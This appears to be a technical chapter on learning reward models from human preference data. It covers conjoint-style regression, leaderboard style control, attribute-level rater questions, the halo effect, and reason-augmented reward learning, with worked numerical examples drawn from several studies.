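*Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) adapted the method for political science. In one experiment, 311 Americans each saw six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates. Every candidate had eight attributes, including religion, profession, income and military service, and a computer chose each value at random. The attributes allow 186,624 different candidates, of which the survey could show at most 3,732. That was enough to estimate the effect of a single attribute such as military service, because random assignment makes candidates with and without it alike on average in everything else.

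The average marginal component effect is the change in the probability that people choose a candidate when one attribute switches from one value to another, averaged over respondents and all the other attributes of both candidates. To estimate it for military service, a researcher can take the share of veterans that respondents chose and subtract the share of non-veterans they chose.

This calculation doesn't need the logistic formula or the weighted sum, but it assumes that earlier pairs don't affect later choices and that the order of the candidates on the screen makes no difference. Researchers can partly check both assumptions in the data. The calculation can't cover combinations that never appear. In a second experiment, about immigrants, Hainmueller and colleagues excluded profiles of research scientists without a college education, so the results contain no evidence about them.

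A logistic weight is less robust, even when the attributes are random. For the rater with weights of 1.5 on correctness and 0.5 on detail, if one answer in each pair is correct and a coin decides which one is detailed, the detailed answer wins 57% of the time. A developer who leaves correctness out of the regression would then estimate the weight on detail as 0.3 instead of 0.5. The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because the choices look more random than they are when correctness is left out.

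The average effect has a different limitation because it depends on the mix of profiles in the study. Suppose a rater has a weight of 0.5 on detail, and half of the answers are detailed. If all the answers are equally correct, adding detail raises an answer's chance of winning by 12 percentage points. If half of them are wrong and the rater's weight on correctness is 5, the rater nearly always picks a correct answer over a wrong one, so the effect of detail falls to 6 points even though the rater's preferences are the same. A developer who needs attribute weights for a reward model therefore can't simply copy average effects from a study with a different mix of answers.

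### When the average and the majority disagree

The average effect also combines the preferences of people who want different things. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) argue in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that it can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference. Political scientists nevertheless often treat a positive effect as a sign that most voters prefer the attribute.

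Suppose five raters compare answers that are correct or incorrect and that do or don't contain a list, with all four combinations equally common. Three choose by correctness and, when that is equal, prefer the answer without a list. The other two choose by whether the answer contains a list and use correctness only to break ties.

| Raters | What decides their choice | Effect of adding a list on the chance of winning |
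|---|---|---|
| Three | Correctness, then no list | −25 points |
| Two | A list, then correctness | +50 points |
| All five | | +5 points |

Three out of five raters would rather not have a list, but the average effect of adding one is positive because the two who like lists care about them more.

Defenders of the average effect accept this arithmetic. They reply that the average effect measures the change in a candidate's expected vote share, which most election research studies, and that strength of preference should count when candidates differ in many ways at once. For example, most voters might prefer a right-handed candidate to an otherwise identical left-handed one, but handedness would almost never decide a real vote. The average effect would be close to zero, while the share of voters who prefer right-handed candidates would be large and misleading. That share is also hard to estimate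 because each person sees only a few pairs.

The same thing happens in a reward model trained on all five raters' choices. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to them gives a weight of about 2.2 on correctness and 0.3 on lists. When two answers are equally correct, the model predicts that the one with a list will be chosen 57% of the time, though only 40% of the raters would choose it. This is an error if the developer wants to follow the majority, but not if the developer wants to give strong preferences more influence.

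### Regressing a reward model's scores

Nobody randomised the attributes in the large public datasets of chatbot answers, so the regressions that follow describe associations. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used a regression to find out which attributes a reward model rewards. The data were 160,800 pairs of texts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, in which raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled both texts in each pair on 19 yes-or-no attributes. Training was supposed to reward two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model might learn to reward the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, by accident.

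Revel and colleagues used regression to predict the reward model's score instead of the rater's choice. Because the score is a number, linear regression was enough. They gave each pair its own constant, which removes whatever the two texts have in common, much as subtracting one text's values from the other's does. They also dropped attributes that could be predicted too well from the others, to keep the estimates stable.

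The coefficients, called feature imprints, differed between two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The first model was trained on three datasets, and the second on those three plus Anthropic's. The first scored harmless texts 0.85 lower than harmful ones with the same other labels, while the second scored them 2.09 higher. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Developers would want both changes, although the second model still rewarded eloquence substantially.

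The second model gave the rater's preferred text the higher score in 74% of pairs, compared with 57% for the first. On pairs where both models disagreed with the rater, GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the rater's choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% on pairs where both models agreed with the rater. Revel and colleagues conclude that the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the raters'. For pairs whose two texts are very similar, they also suggest that the raters' choices may be noisy or that the reward model may be unable to tell the texts apart.

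### Attributes found by an algorithm

A list written in advance contains only the attributes that somebody thought of. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to generate candidate attributes instead. They converted each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct this difference from 32 features, with only about four active for each pair. This restriction encourages each feature to represent one recognisable difference, such as the use of emojis.

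GPT-5 described each feature after reading five pairs in which it was strong. A smaller language model then used each description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the description only if the labels correlated with the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed this check. Finally, the researchers fit a logistic regression of the raters' choices on the features, with the difference in word count as an extra term.

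The features show which attributes vary within pairs, so a developer can check this variation before paying raters to choose. Two of the seven datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave raters the same instructions. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model refused. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model that the researchers had asked for diverse values, and they differed more in content.

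Movva and colleagues measured predictive power with AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features reached 0.672 on average, compared with 0.766 for a reward model with 3 billion parameters. A handful of readable attributes therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance.

The preferences differed widely between datasets. The table shows how much an answer's predicted win rate changes when it has the attribute and the other answer doesn't, with length held fixed.

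| Dataset | Attribute | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| hh-rlhf | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice on mindset | +17 |
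| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 |

Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate in the Reddit and Chatbot Arena data but lowered it in hh-rlhf. Developers often mix such datasets to train one reward model, which then has to fit contradictory evidence.

The negative coefficient for sustainability probably reflects raters' dislike of irrelevant material rather than hostility to environmentalism. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the question, and three quarters of Community Alignment's raters describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability in answers to questions about it.

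For refusals in Chatbot Arena, by contrast, the regression seems to have measured a real preference, though one that a developer may not want to teach. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer refused a toxic request, the other often complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 such pairs and trained new reward models. Accuracy on the safety questions in *RewardBench 2* rose from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%, while results on the other questions didn't change significantly.

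This intervention kept all the comparisons, whereas Zhang, Xiong and colleagues deleted some. But reversing a choice replaces the rater's judgement with the developer's, so the developer needs to be confident about which answer is better.

Community Alignment also records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how weights vary between raters. They assumed the weights follow a bell curve and estimated its centre and spread. Raters disagreed most about paragraphs versus bullet points. The average rater strongly preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The average effect alone would hide this minority, though its estimated size depends on the bell-curve assumption. Giving each rater their own weight on this one attribute, fitted to up to 16 of their conversations, improved AUC on their other conversations by up to 1.1%.

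### Style control on leaderboards

Chatbot leaderboards use the same regression to remove the influence of length and formatting. A leaderboard based on pairwise votes fits the Bradley–Terry model with one rating, s, for each chatbot. Style control adds terms for how the answers of two chatbots, X and Y, look:

P(X's answer chosen) = σ(s_X − s_Y + w₁ × difference in length + w₂ × difference in formatting)

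The regression estimates the ratings and the style weights together, and the leaderboard then ranks chatbots by their ratings alone. Suppose X beats Y in 60% of votes, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds. If X's answers are usually longer and length accounts for 0.3 of that lead, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to winning about 53% of votes between answers of the same length.

The weight on length is estimated from how votes between the same chatbots change when one of them writes more than usual. A chatbot that is both wordy and good doesn't by itself raise this weight, because its rating accounts for its average quality. But a chatbot's answer to a particular question may be longer because it contains more substance, and style control will then also remove credit for that substance.

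Deciding what to subtract also means judging what should count. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Chatbot Arena's ratings after reversing the unsafe choices, 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 Elo points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of votes instead of half.

### Missing attributes and faulty labels

Without randomisation, leaving out of the regression an attribute that affects choices can bias the estimated effects of any attributes correlated with it. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure their features cause the choices. They also left out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. On factual questions, where correctness matters most, the method could therefore miss it and attribute its effect to detail or formatting.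 Revel and colleagues likewise had no systematic way to find every attribute that a reward model might learn by accident.

A complete list of attributes can still give wrong weights if the attributes affect each other's value. *Preference Measurement* gives the example of a fast processor that is worth more in a laptop with a good screen. If the regression has no term for the combination, it includes that extra value in the separate weights for the processor and the screen. *Preference learning in shades of gray* added length, toxicity, refusals and similarity to the prompt as inputs to reward models. Each attribute had a weak effect alone, but their interactions influenced what the models learned.

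Errors in the attribute labels cause a similar problem, even when the list of attributes is complete and their effects add up. Suppose again that a rater has a weight of 2 on correctness and 0 on detail, and that the two attributes have a correlation of 0.63. A program measures detail perfectly, but a language model labels correctness, and random error makes up 30% of the variance in its labels. In the linear approximation, the estimated weights are 1.2 for correctness and 0.5 for detail. Leaving correctness out would have given detail a weight of 1.26, so moderately noisy labels produce over 40% of that error. Attributes that are easy to measure, such as length, gain weight at the expense of those that are hard to judge.

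Such errors are likely in practice. Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them. In Movva and colleagues' study, the average correlation between a feature and the labels based on its description was only 0.33, so a description such as "uses emojis" may only loosely summarize what the feature measures.

### The raters' weights and the reward model's weights

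Movva and colleagues' coefficients describe raters, while Revel and colleagues' describe a reward model. A developer who wants to know whether a reward model has learned to reward the wrong attribute needs both sets of coefficients, and might run the two regressions on the same pairs with the same labels. If the coefficient for bold text is near zero for the raters but large for the reward model, something has probably gone wrong in training.

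Agreement between the two is less reassuring. Suppose raters care only about correctness, the reward model rewards only detail, and correctness is missing from the list of attributes. Detail gets a positive coefficient in the raters' regression because it correlates with correctness, and a positive coefficient in the reward model's regression because the model rewards it. The two coefficients could be identical even though the reward model rewards the wrong attribute.

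It is easier to find out which attributes affect a reward model's score than which ones influenced the raters. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of sparse features, so a developer can read the weights directly. With an ordinary reward model, a developer can edit an answer and score it again. Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1% of their pairs in a different tone, and agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. When the preferred text became less positive, the odds of the reward model switching to the other text rose by 13%. Neither method explains why the raters chose as they did, and a rater would need to make a new judgement about an edited answer.

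## Asking raters to compare each attribute

A developer can use regression to infer from many choices which attributes mattered to a rater. The developer can also ask the rater directly, either after or instead of asking which outcome is better. The wording matters because questions that sound alike produce different evidence.

| Question | What a developer learns from the answer |
|---|---|
| Which attribute was most responsible for your choice? | Which attribute contributed most to the difference in reward |
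| Do you prefer the tone of A or the tone of B? | Which kind of tone the rater likes |
| Which answer is more accurate? | Which answer has more of the attribute, in the rater's judgement |

A rater can be certain that A is more accurate than B without caring about accuracy, and can prefer A's tone whether they care about tone a lot or hardly at all. Only asking which attributes were responsible for the rater's overall choice gives direct evidence about attribute weights.

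### Naming the decisive attribute

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) used a driving simulator to show people two ways of driving through the same traffic. People chose the one they preferred and named the feature most responsible for their preference. The seven features included speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane.

To learn from such answers, an algorithm needs an assumption about how people arrive at them. Basu and colleagues assume that people tend to name the attribute that contributed most to the difference in reward. If w is an attribute's weight and d is the difference between the two outcomes on that attribute, then:

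P(rater names attribute k) = e^(c·wₖ|dₖ|) / (e^(c·w₁|d₁|) + … + e^(c·wₙ|dₙ|))

The number c measures how reliably the rater identifies the largest contribution. When c is 0, the rater names attributes at random, and when c is very high, the rater is always right.

The rater's choice between a correct, detailed answer and an incorrect, brief one depended only on the sum of the two weights. If c is 1, the rater names correctness with probability σ(w₁ − w₂), which depends on the difference between the weights.

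| Weights (correctness, detail) | Chooses the correct, detailed answer | Names correctness as the reason |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the truth | 88% | 88% |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 12% |

A developer would get the same percentages as those in the last column by asking the rater to choose between a correct, brief answer and an incorrect, detailed one. The question can therefore substitute for this kind of pair, which the data lack.

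This works only if the developer has a good estimate of c. If the rater's c is 0.5, the rater names correctness 73% of the time, and a developer who assumes c is 1 will conclude that the weights are 1.5 and 0.5. Basu and colleagues estimated c from a pilot with a few people. In simulations where people named features more randomly than the algorithm assumed, asking the question helped less, and at worst the results were about as good as with choices alone.

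Ten students then trained the simulated car to suit their own tastes. Each judged 20 pairs with the extra question and 20 without, and the researchers learned a reward from each set. In ten new traffic situations, the students preferred the driving learned with the extra question 74% of the time.

The two methods didn't take equal effort, since 20 pairs with the extra question required 40 answers. They also used different pairs, because the algorithm favoured pairs that differed in only a few features when it was going to ask about features. Such pairs help to separate attributes even without the question, and they may also be easier to judge. By the pilot's estimates, if two drives differed in reward by 0.5, people would pick the better one about 94% of the time when they also answered the feature question, compared with 69% when they didn't.

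Letting people answer "I don't know" to the feature question helped too. In a simulation with one set of true weights, the probability the algorithm assigned to weights close to the true ones rose from about 0.6 to 0.8. But when the algorithm also accounted for likely "I don't know" answers when selecting pairs, that probability fell to 0.23. This surprised Basu and colleagues, who suspect that their rule for selecting pairs caused the drop.

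### Preferences about each attribute

Peng and colleagues ask about every attribute in turn. After choosing between two mushrooms, a rater says whether the colour of A or the colour of B is preferable, then does the same for size, and so on. The reward model gives each mushroom a separate attribute score for its colour, its size and every other attribute, and a final layer combines these scores into one reward. Training minimises a joint loss:

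loss = (1 − β) × outcome loss + β × attribute loss

The outcome loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss for the choice between whole mushrooms. The attribute loss applies the same formula to each attribute score and adds up the results. The developer sets β between 0 and 1 to decide how much the attribute answers count. A value of 0.5 worked best in Peng and colleagues' experiments.

Suppose a rater prefers mushroom A to mushroom B as a whole and also prefers A's colour and shape. The model scores A 1 higher than B on colour but 0.5 lower on shape, and both weights in the final layer are 1, so A's reward is 0.5 higher. The outcome loss is 0.47. Alone, it would push A's two scores up equally, although the model ranks the mushrooms wrongly only on shape. The attribute loss is 0.31 for colour and 0.97 for shape, and it pushes A's shape score up more than twice as hard as its colour score. With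 β at 0.5, the joint loss is 0.88.

The attribute loss contains the attribute scores but not the weights in the final layer. A thousand answers about colour can show that a rater prefers green to brown, but learning how the rater trades off a green cap against a pleasant smell still requires choices between whole mushrooms.

### Swapping the attributes that raters leave out

Asking raters about every attribute becomes tedious when there are many attributes. Peng and colleagues therefore also ask raters to describe the attributes that mattered to their choice, and infer that any attribute a rater leaves out was irrelevant. They call this approach pragmatic, after the branch of linguistics that studies what speakers convey beyond their literal words.

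The algorithm uses this inference to create new training pairs. In the paper's example, two outcomes have the attribute values (0, 1) and (10, 2). The rater prefers (0, 1) and says the first attribute, which might be the amount of poison in a mushroom, was the important one. The algorithm swaps the values of the second attribute, which gives (0, 2) and (10, 1), and records a preference for (0, 2).

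In the original pair, the preferred mushroom has less of both attributes, so the choice could reflect a dislike of either. In the new pair, the preferred mushroom has less of the first attribute but more of the second. Any nonzero weight on the second attribute makes one of the two choices more probable and the other less probable, and a model trained on just these two pairs has the lowest loss when that weight is 0.

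The same step supplies the missing comparison in the example about correctness and detail. If a rater prefers the correct, detailed answer and mentions only correctness, the step creates a second record in which a correct, brief answer beats an incorrect, detailed one. A description adds more pairs when the outcomes differ in more attributes. If two mushrooms differ in six attributes and the rater mentions one, the other five can be swapped in 31 combinations, which adds 31 pairs.

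No rater made those extra choices, and the inference behind them can be wrong. Consider a rater with a weight of 1.5 on correctness and 0.5 on detail who mentions only correctness because it matters most. If asked, this rater would choose a correct, brief answer over an incorrect, detailed one 73% of the time. But the swapped pairs use the same 88% rate as the original pairs, so the reward model ends up with weights of 2 and 0 and ignores detail, even though the rater values it.

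Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only values that appear in the pair. If two answers are equally polite, the rater has no reason to mention politeness, but swapping identical values changes nothing. They also describe a version that would give unmentioned attributes any possible value, which could lead to recording that the rater would still prefer an answer after it had become rude.

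Swapping is easy when an outcome is a list of values. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard with text. For example, a developer would have to exchange the toxicity of two answers without changing anything else.

### Mushrooms, flights and 36 people

In the main simulation, mushrooms had six attributes (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell) with three possible values each. The true reward depended on one, three or all six attributes. A program answered every question perfectly, so the swapped pairs always had the right label.

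The attribute questions and the swapped pairs each produced an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than choices between whole mushrooms did, and combining them worked best. The gain was largest when few attributes mattered. Learning from choices alone requires evidence that each irrelevant attribute has zero weight, while a description that mentions only one attribute rules out the other five. When all six matter, a complete description mentions every attribute, so there are none left to swap.

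The second task used descriptions of flight preferences that people had written for earlier research, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". Each flight had eight attributes, including price, number of stops and airline. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4 to convert each description into a list of relevant attributes. Across 20 reward functions, the combined method again needed fewer comparisons than learning from choices alone.

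Peng and colleagues then gave the mushroom task to 36 people, 12 for each type of question. One group only chose between mushrooms, another also stated a preference on every attribute, and the third also described the important attributes in words. Everyone judged 30 pairs. Reward models trained on their answers showed the same pattern as in the simulation.

People who answered questions about every attribute found the task harder and took longer than those who only chose between mushrooms. For people who described the important attributes, neither difference was statistically significant, but with 12 people per group, a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed. The result is also odd because, according to the paper's procedure, this group answered the questions about every attribute too.

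The researchers also gave participants a reward function to apply, rather than asking about their own tastes, and trained them to calculate a mushroom's tastiness from it. Participants could therefore look up which attributes mattered. People who can report weights from a sheet of paper may not know the weights behind their own choices. Basu and colleagues' ten students did use their own preferences, which makes that small study more relevant to this question.

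Attribute questions can also mislead when a preference doesn't split into attributes. Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers a football to a basketball but has no separate views on the bounciness, colour or size of balls. That person could still answer a question about bounciness, and the reward model would learn from the answer.

### The halo effect

Questions about individual attributes help only if raters judge the attributes separately. The halo effect is the tendency for an overall impression, or one striking attribute, to influence a rater's judgement of everything else. Psychologists have studied it for about a century.

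The halo effect can make raters seem to value an attribute they don't care about. Suppose a rater cares only about correctness. After each choice, the developer asks which answer has the better tone. Tone is unrelated to correctness in these pairs, but 30% of the time the rater doesn't consider tone and names the answer they chose. The tone answers then match the rater's choices in 65% of pairs instead of 50%.

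The developer then runs a logistic regression of the choices on the attribute answers, coding each answer as 1 for A and −1 for B. Correctness gets the right weight, 2, but tone gets 0.62 instead of 0. More data won't correct this, because the choice influenced the tone answer rather than the other way round.

Researchers can look for the effect by asking about each attribute separately. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, Ito and Kashima (2024) had crowdworkers rate 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In one version, each task asked about a single criterion, and the tasks for different criteria appeared on different days. In the other, workers rated all five criteria at once. The table shows how much a worker's ratings of the same text varied across criteria.

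| Texts | Variance when asked separately | Variance when asked together |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Personal profiles | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Average ratings barely changed, but workers distinguished less between criteria when they rated them together than when they rated them separately. Ito and Kashima attribute this to the halo effect. Part of the difference may arise because people's mood and attention vary when they rate the same text on different days, which adds variance to the separate ratings.

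They also tried to correct for the effect with a statistical model that estimates each worker's general impression of each text. In most tests, the correction improved estimates of a text's general quality. The results for individual criteria, which a developer would need to separate the attributes, were less stable.

Attribute ratings can be correlated without a halo effect. People who write coherently also tend to spell well, so even an unbiased rater would give correlated scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring by people and language models, found correlations of 0.54 to 0.74 between the scores that trained human raters gave for different traits, and attributes them mostly to real differences in ability. To isolate the halo effect, the audit measured the correlation that remained after a statistical model accounted for these differences. The estimated size of a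 halo effect can depend heavily on the method used. For the same human raters, the remaining correlation ranged from 0 to 0.26 when the model included only human scores, but from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included scores from language models.

### Using different raters for each question

If one person chooses the better answer and another judges its attributes, the second person can't copy the first one's choice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), for example, one group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of chatbot answers from 1 to 5, and a different group marked whether each answer contained any of ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition or an unjustified refusal.

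The researchers then used regression to predict the quality ratings from the errors. Refusals lowered the ratings most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. The raters may have cared less about factual errors, or missed many of them. The regression may also have understated the effect of factual errors, because the crowdworkers disagreed more about them than about refusals, and noisy labels usually shrink a coefficient.

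The design doesn't eliminate the halo effect, because the people who mark errors still read the whole answer. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a chatbot had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to contain false statements, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the prompt. The crowdworkers still marked these answers as less factual and more self-contradictory. They didn't mark the answers down for repetition or refusal, which are easier to see. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an opinion of an answer and, if they think it is bad, expect it to contain errors.

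### Four attributes and an overall winner

In HUMAINE, a project by Prolific, the same people make attribute-level comparisons and an overall choice. Prolific sells data collection, so it has a commercial interest in such judgements being seen as valuable, but some of its results cast doubt on how separate these judgements are.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports results from HUMAINE, with 23,404 participants and 28 chatbots. Each participant talks to two anonymous chatbots at once about a topic of their choice. They then say which was better, or call a tie, on four attributes: task performance; communication style; how smoothly the conversation went; and trust, ethics and safety. They also pick an overall winner.

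The researchers reduced a much longer list to these four attributes. In a pilot, 514 people rated chatbots on 30 scales, and the researchers tried to fit a statistical model with five underlying qualities. The estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the ratings contained no usable distinction between the two, and they merged them.

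The remaining attributes differ greatly in how often people can choose between the chatbots. Participants called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may be equally safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely bring out the differences. Either way, most of these votes don't help estimate how much people value safety. Without a tie option, many participants might have named their overall favourite, which would have hidden the problem.

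By June 2026, the project covered 51 chatbots. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* groups nearly 49,000 votes with a clear winner by how raters' answers on each attribute relate to their overall choice. Some of these patterns give more evidence than others about how much weight each attribute has in that choice.

| Pattern | Share of votes | Evidence about attribute weights |
|---|---|---|
| No attribute goes against the winner, and at most one is tied | 42% | Little, because almost any positive weights predict the same choice |
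| Some attributes favour the winner and the others are tied | 41% | Some, because the tied attributes can't explain the choice |
| At least one attribute goes against the winner | 17% | Most, because the attributes on the winner's side outweighed it |

A halo effect turns some real conflicts into apparent agreement, so it removes the votes that would be most useful for estimating exchange rates.

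Prolific found that a single factor explains 65% of the variance in the five answers, and called this a halo effect. If every pair of answers were equally correlated, the correlation would be about 0.6. A correlation of this size only doubles the variance of each weight in a regression on the four attributes, which matters little in a dataset this large. The single factor also doesn't prove a halo effect, because some chatbots may be better at everything, and the overall winner is one of the five answers.

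Differences between raters are stronger evidence, because raters would not have habits of their own if the correlations came only from the chatbots' real qualities. People who judged more than one pair of chatbots repeated their own pattern of answers 2.7 times as often as chance would predict, even with new chatbots and topics. Prolific classes about 27% of those with at least five comparisons as people who usually favour one chatbot on everything.

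Prolific also tried to predict the overall winner from the conversations, using measures such as length and flattery together with quality scores from a language model. One version predicted the winner directly, and another first predicted the four attribute answers and then combined them. Both were about 66% accurate. Prolific suspects that the similarity to the 65% figure is not a coincidence, but this is speculative because 66% is a share of correct predictions and 65% is a share of variance.

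### Cost and agreement

The cost of attribute questions depends mostly on whether the rater has to read the outcomes again. In HUMAINE, a participant spends about 15 minutes on the task and earns £9 an hour, so all five answers together cost about £2.25. Most of that time goes on the conversations, which would be needed even if the participant only picked an overall winner. Asking about each criterion separately protects against the halo effect, but it cost Ito and Kashima twice as much. They paid workers $0.05 to rate a text on five criteria together and $0.02 for each criterion rated separately, or $0.10 for all five.

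Even at that price, attribute questions could save money when attributes are strongly correlated, because ordinary choices then require many more pairs. Questions that double the cost of each pair lower the total cost if they more than halve the number of pairs needed.

Some developers skip the comparison and ask raters whether a single outcome passes on one attribute. For *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) collected pass or fail labels for AI-generated videos on attributes such as whether the physics was plausible and whether subjects looked deformed. They then paired videos that passed with videos that failed, so 50 of each would give 2,500 comparisons. When five people labelled a sample in both ways, they agreed 77% of the time on single videos and 55% on pairs. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.49 on single videos and 0.35 on pairs, where 1 is perfect.

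Zhao and colleagues' art experts, by contrast, agreed more on comparisons than on ratings. Differences between the tasks could be why. A deformed hand is a visible defect, but two videos that both have one are hard to rank. A painting's composition has no obvious standard for what is acceptable. Neither study compared attribute questions with bundled comparisons while keeping everything else the same.

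Agreement also depends on the attribute. On a measure that corrects for chance, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reached 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors. Raters can disagree even when the question is precise. For the reward model benchmark in *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had three computer science PhD students label each pair of outcomes on one written criterion. The researchers threw out 23% of the items because the criterion was invalid and another 15% because the labels conflicted.

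Raters who agree can still be wrong in the same way. Hosking and colleagues had chatbots write some answers confidently and others cautiously, then checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in confident answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. A reward model trained on these factuality labels would learn to reward confidence, even though the raters were asked only about facts.

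## Using the reasons raters give

Asking raters about each attribute requires a list of attributes, which nobody has for many outcomes. Raters can still explain their choices in words. A rater who prefers a robot's movement because it lifted the bigger box has named the attribute that mattered, even if the developer never thought of size. To train on this reason, the developer has to connect the words to what they describe in the outcome. Pragmatic Feature Preferences does this by matching a rater's description to its list of attributes.

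### Turning a reason into a direction

ReCouPLe does without the list. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, designed it for robots whose raters give reasons for their choices. It represents tasks, reasons and outcomes as vectors, which are lists of numbers. T5, a language model, converts the description of the task into a vector t and the stated reason into a vector m, and both stay fixed. A neural network converts the robot's movement A into a vector v(A) of the same length. This network is the only part that training changes. The reward is the dot product of v(A) and t, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

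r(A) = v(A) · t

A vector can also be drawn as an arrow, so a stated reason has a direction. ReCouPLe splits v(A) into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it:

part along the reason = ((v(A) · m) / (m · m)) × m

remaining part = v(A) − part along the reason

Suppose v(A) is (3, 1), m is (1, 0) and t is (0.5, 0.5). The part of v(A) along the reason m is (3, 0), which contributes 1.5 to the reward. The remaining part is (0, 1), which contributes 0.5, so A's reward is 2. Real vectors have many more entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

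When a rater chooses one outcome over another, let D be the difference in reward that comes from the parts along the reason, and E the difference that comes from the remaining parts. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(D + E), which depends only on the total. ReCouPLe uses losses that also depend on how D and E divide it:

reason loss = −log σ(D)

EC loss = E²

IC loss = −log σ(D − E) − log σ(D + E)

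The reason loss is low only if the part along the reason explains the choice by itself. ReCouPLe-EC (for "equality constraint") adds the EC loss, which pushes the remaining parts of the two outcomes towards the same reward. ReCouPLe-IC (for "inequality constraint") instead adds the IC loss, whose first term pushes D above E and whose second term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Both versions also limit the share of the reward that comes from the part along the reason, so that the network doesn't put all of the reward there.

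| Division of the difference in reward | Bradley–Terry loss | Reason loss | EC loss | IC loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0.5, E = 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| D = 2, E = 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.25 |

For any given D, the IC loss is also lowest when E is 0, but it rises more gently than the EC loss. If D is 2, raising E from 0 to 1 adds 0.11 to the IC loss and 1 to the EC loss.

The strict version suits a rater who had only one reason. If a rater has a weight of 1.5 on correctness and 0.5 on detail but mentions only correctness, the EC loss wrongly pushes the reward for detail towards 0. Hwang and colleagues recommend IC when many reasons could explain a choice and the outcomes also differ in other ways that matter. Neither version learns exchange rates from reasons, since "the cube is larger" doesn't show how much size is worth relative to other attributes, such as speed.

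### Cubes whose size and colour coincide

Tien and colleagues showed that simulated robots can learn to pursue attributes that merely accompany success. To see whether reasons prevent this, Hwang and colleagues built simulated scenes in which a robot arm could move either of two cubes. The cubes differed in size, and one was red and the other blue. In the preferred movement, the arm always moved the larger cube, and the reason given was always "the cube is larger". In the Pick task, the larger cube was always red during training and blue during testing, so a reward model that had learned to reward red would favour the wrong movement.

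The table gives each method's accuracy on Pick after the swap. Some reward models received the cubes' sizes, colours and positions as numbers, and others camera images. All methods except the one in the top row also trained on a second task in which the larger cube was always blue.

| Method | Uses reasons | Accuracy from numbers | Accuracy from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, Pick only | No | 54% | 17% |
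| Bradley–Terry, two tasks | No | 60% | 17% |
| RFP | Yes | 62% | 29% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | Yes | 63% | 43% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | Yes | 82% | 71% |

An accuracy of 17% is far below chance, which suggests that the reward model usually relied on colour. Held-out accuracy with the training colours did little to reveal this, because every method scored at least 94% from numbers and 83% from images.

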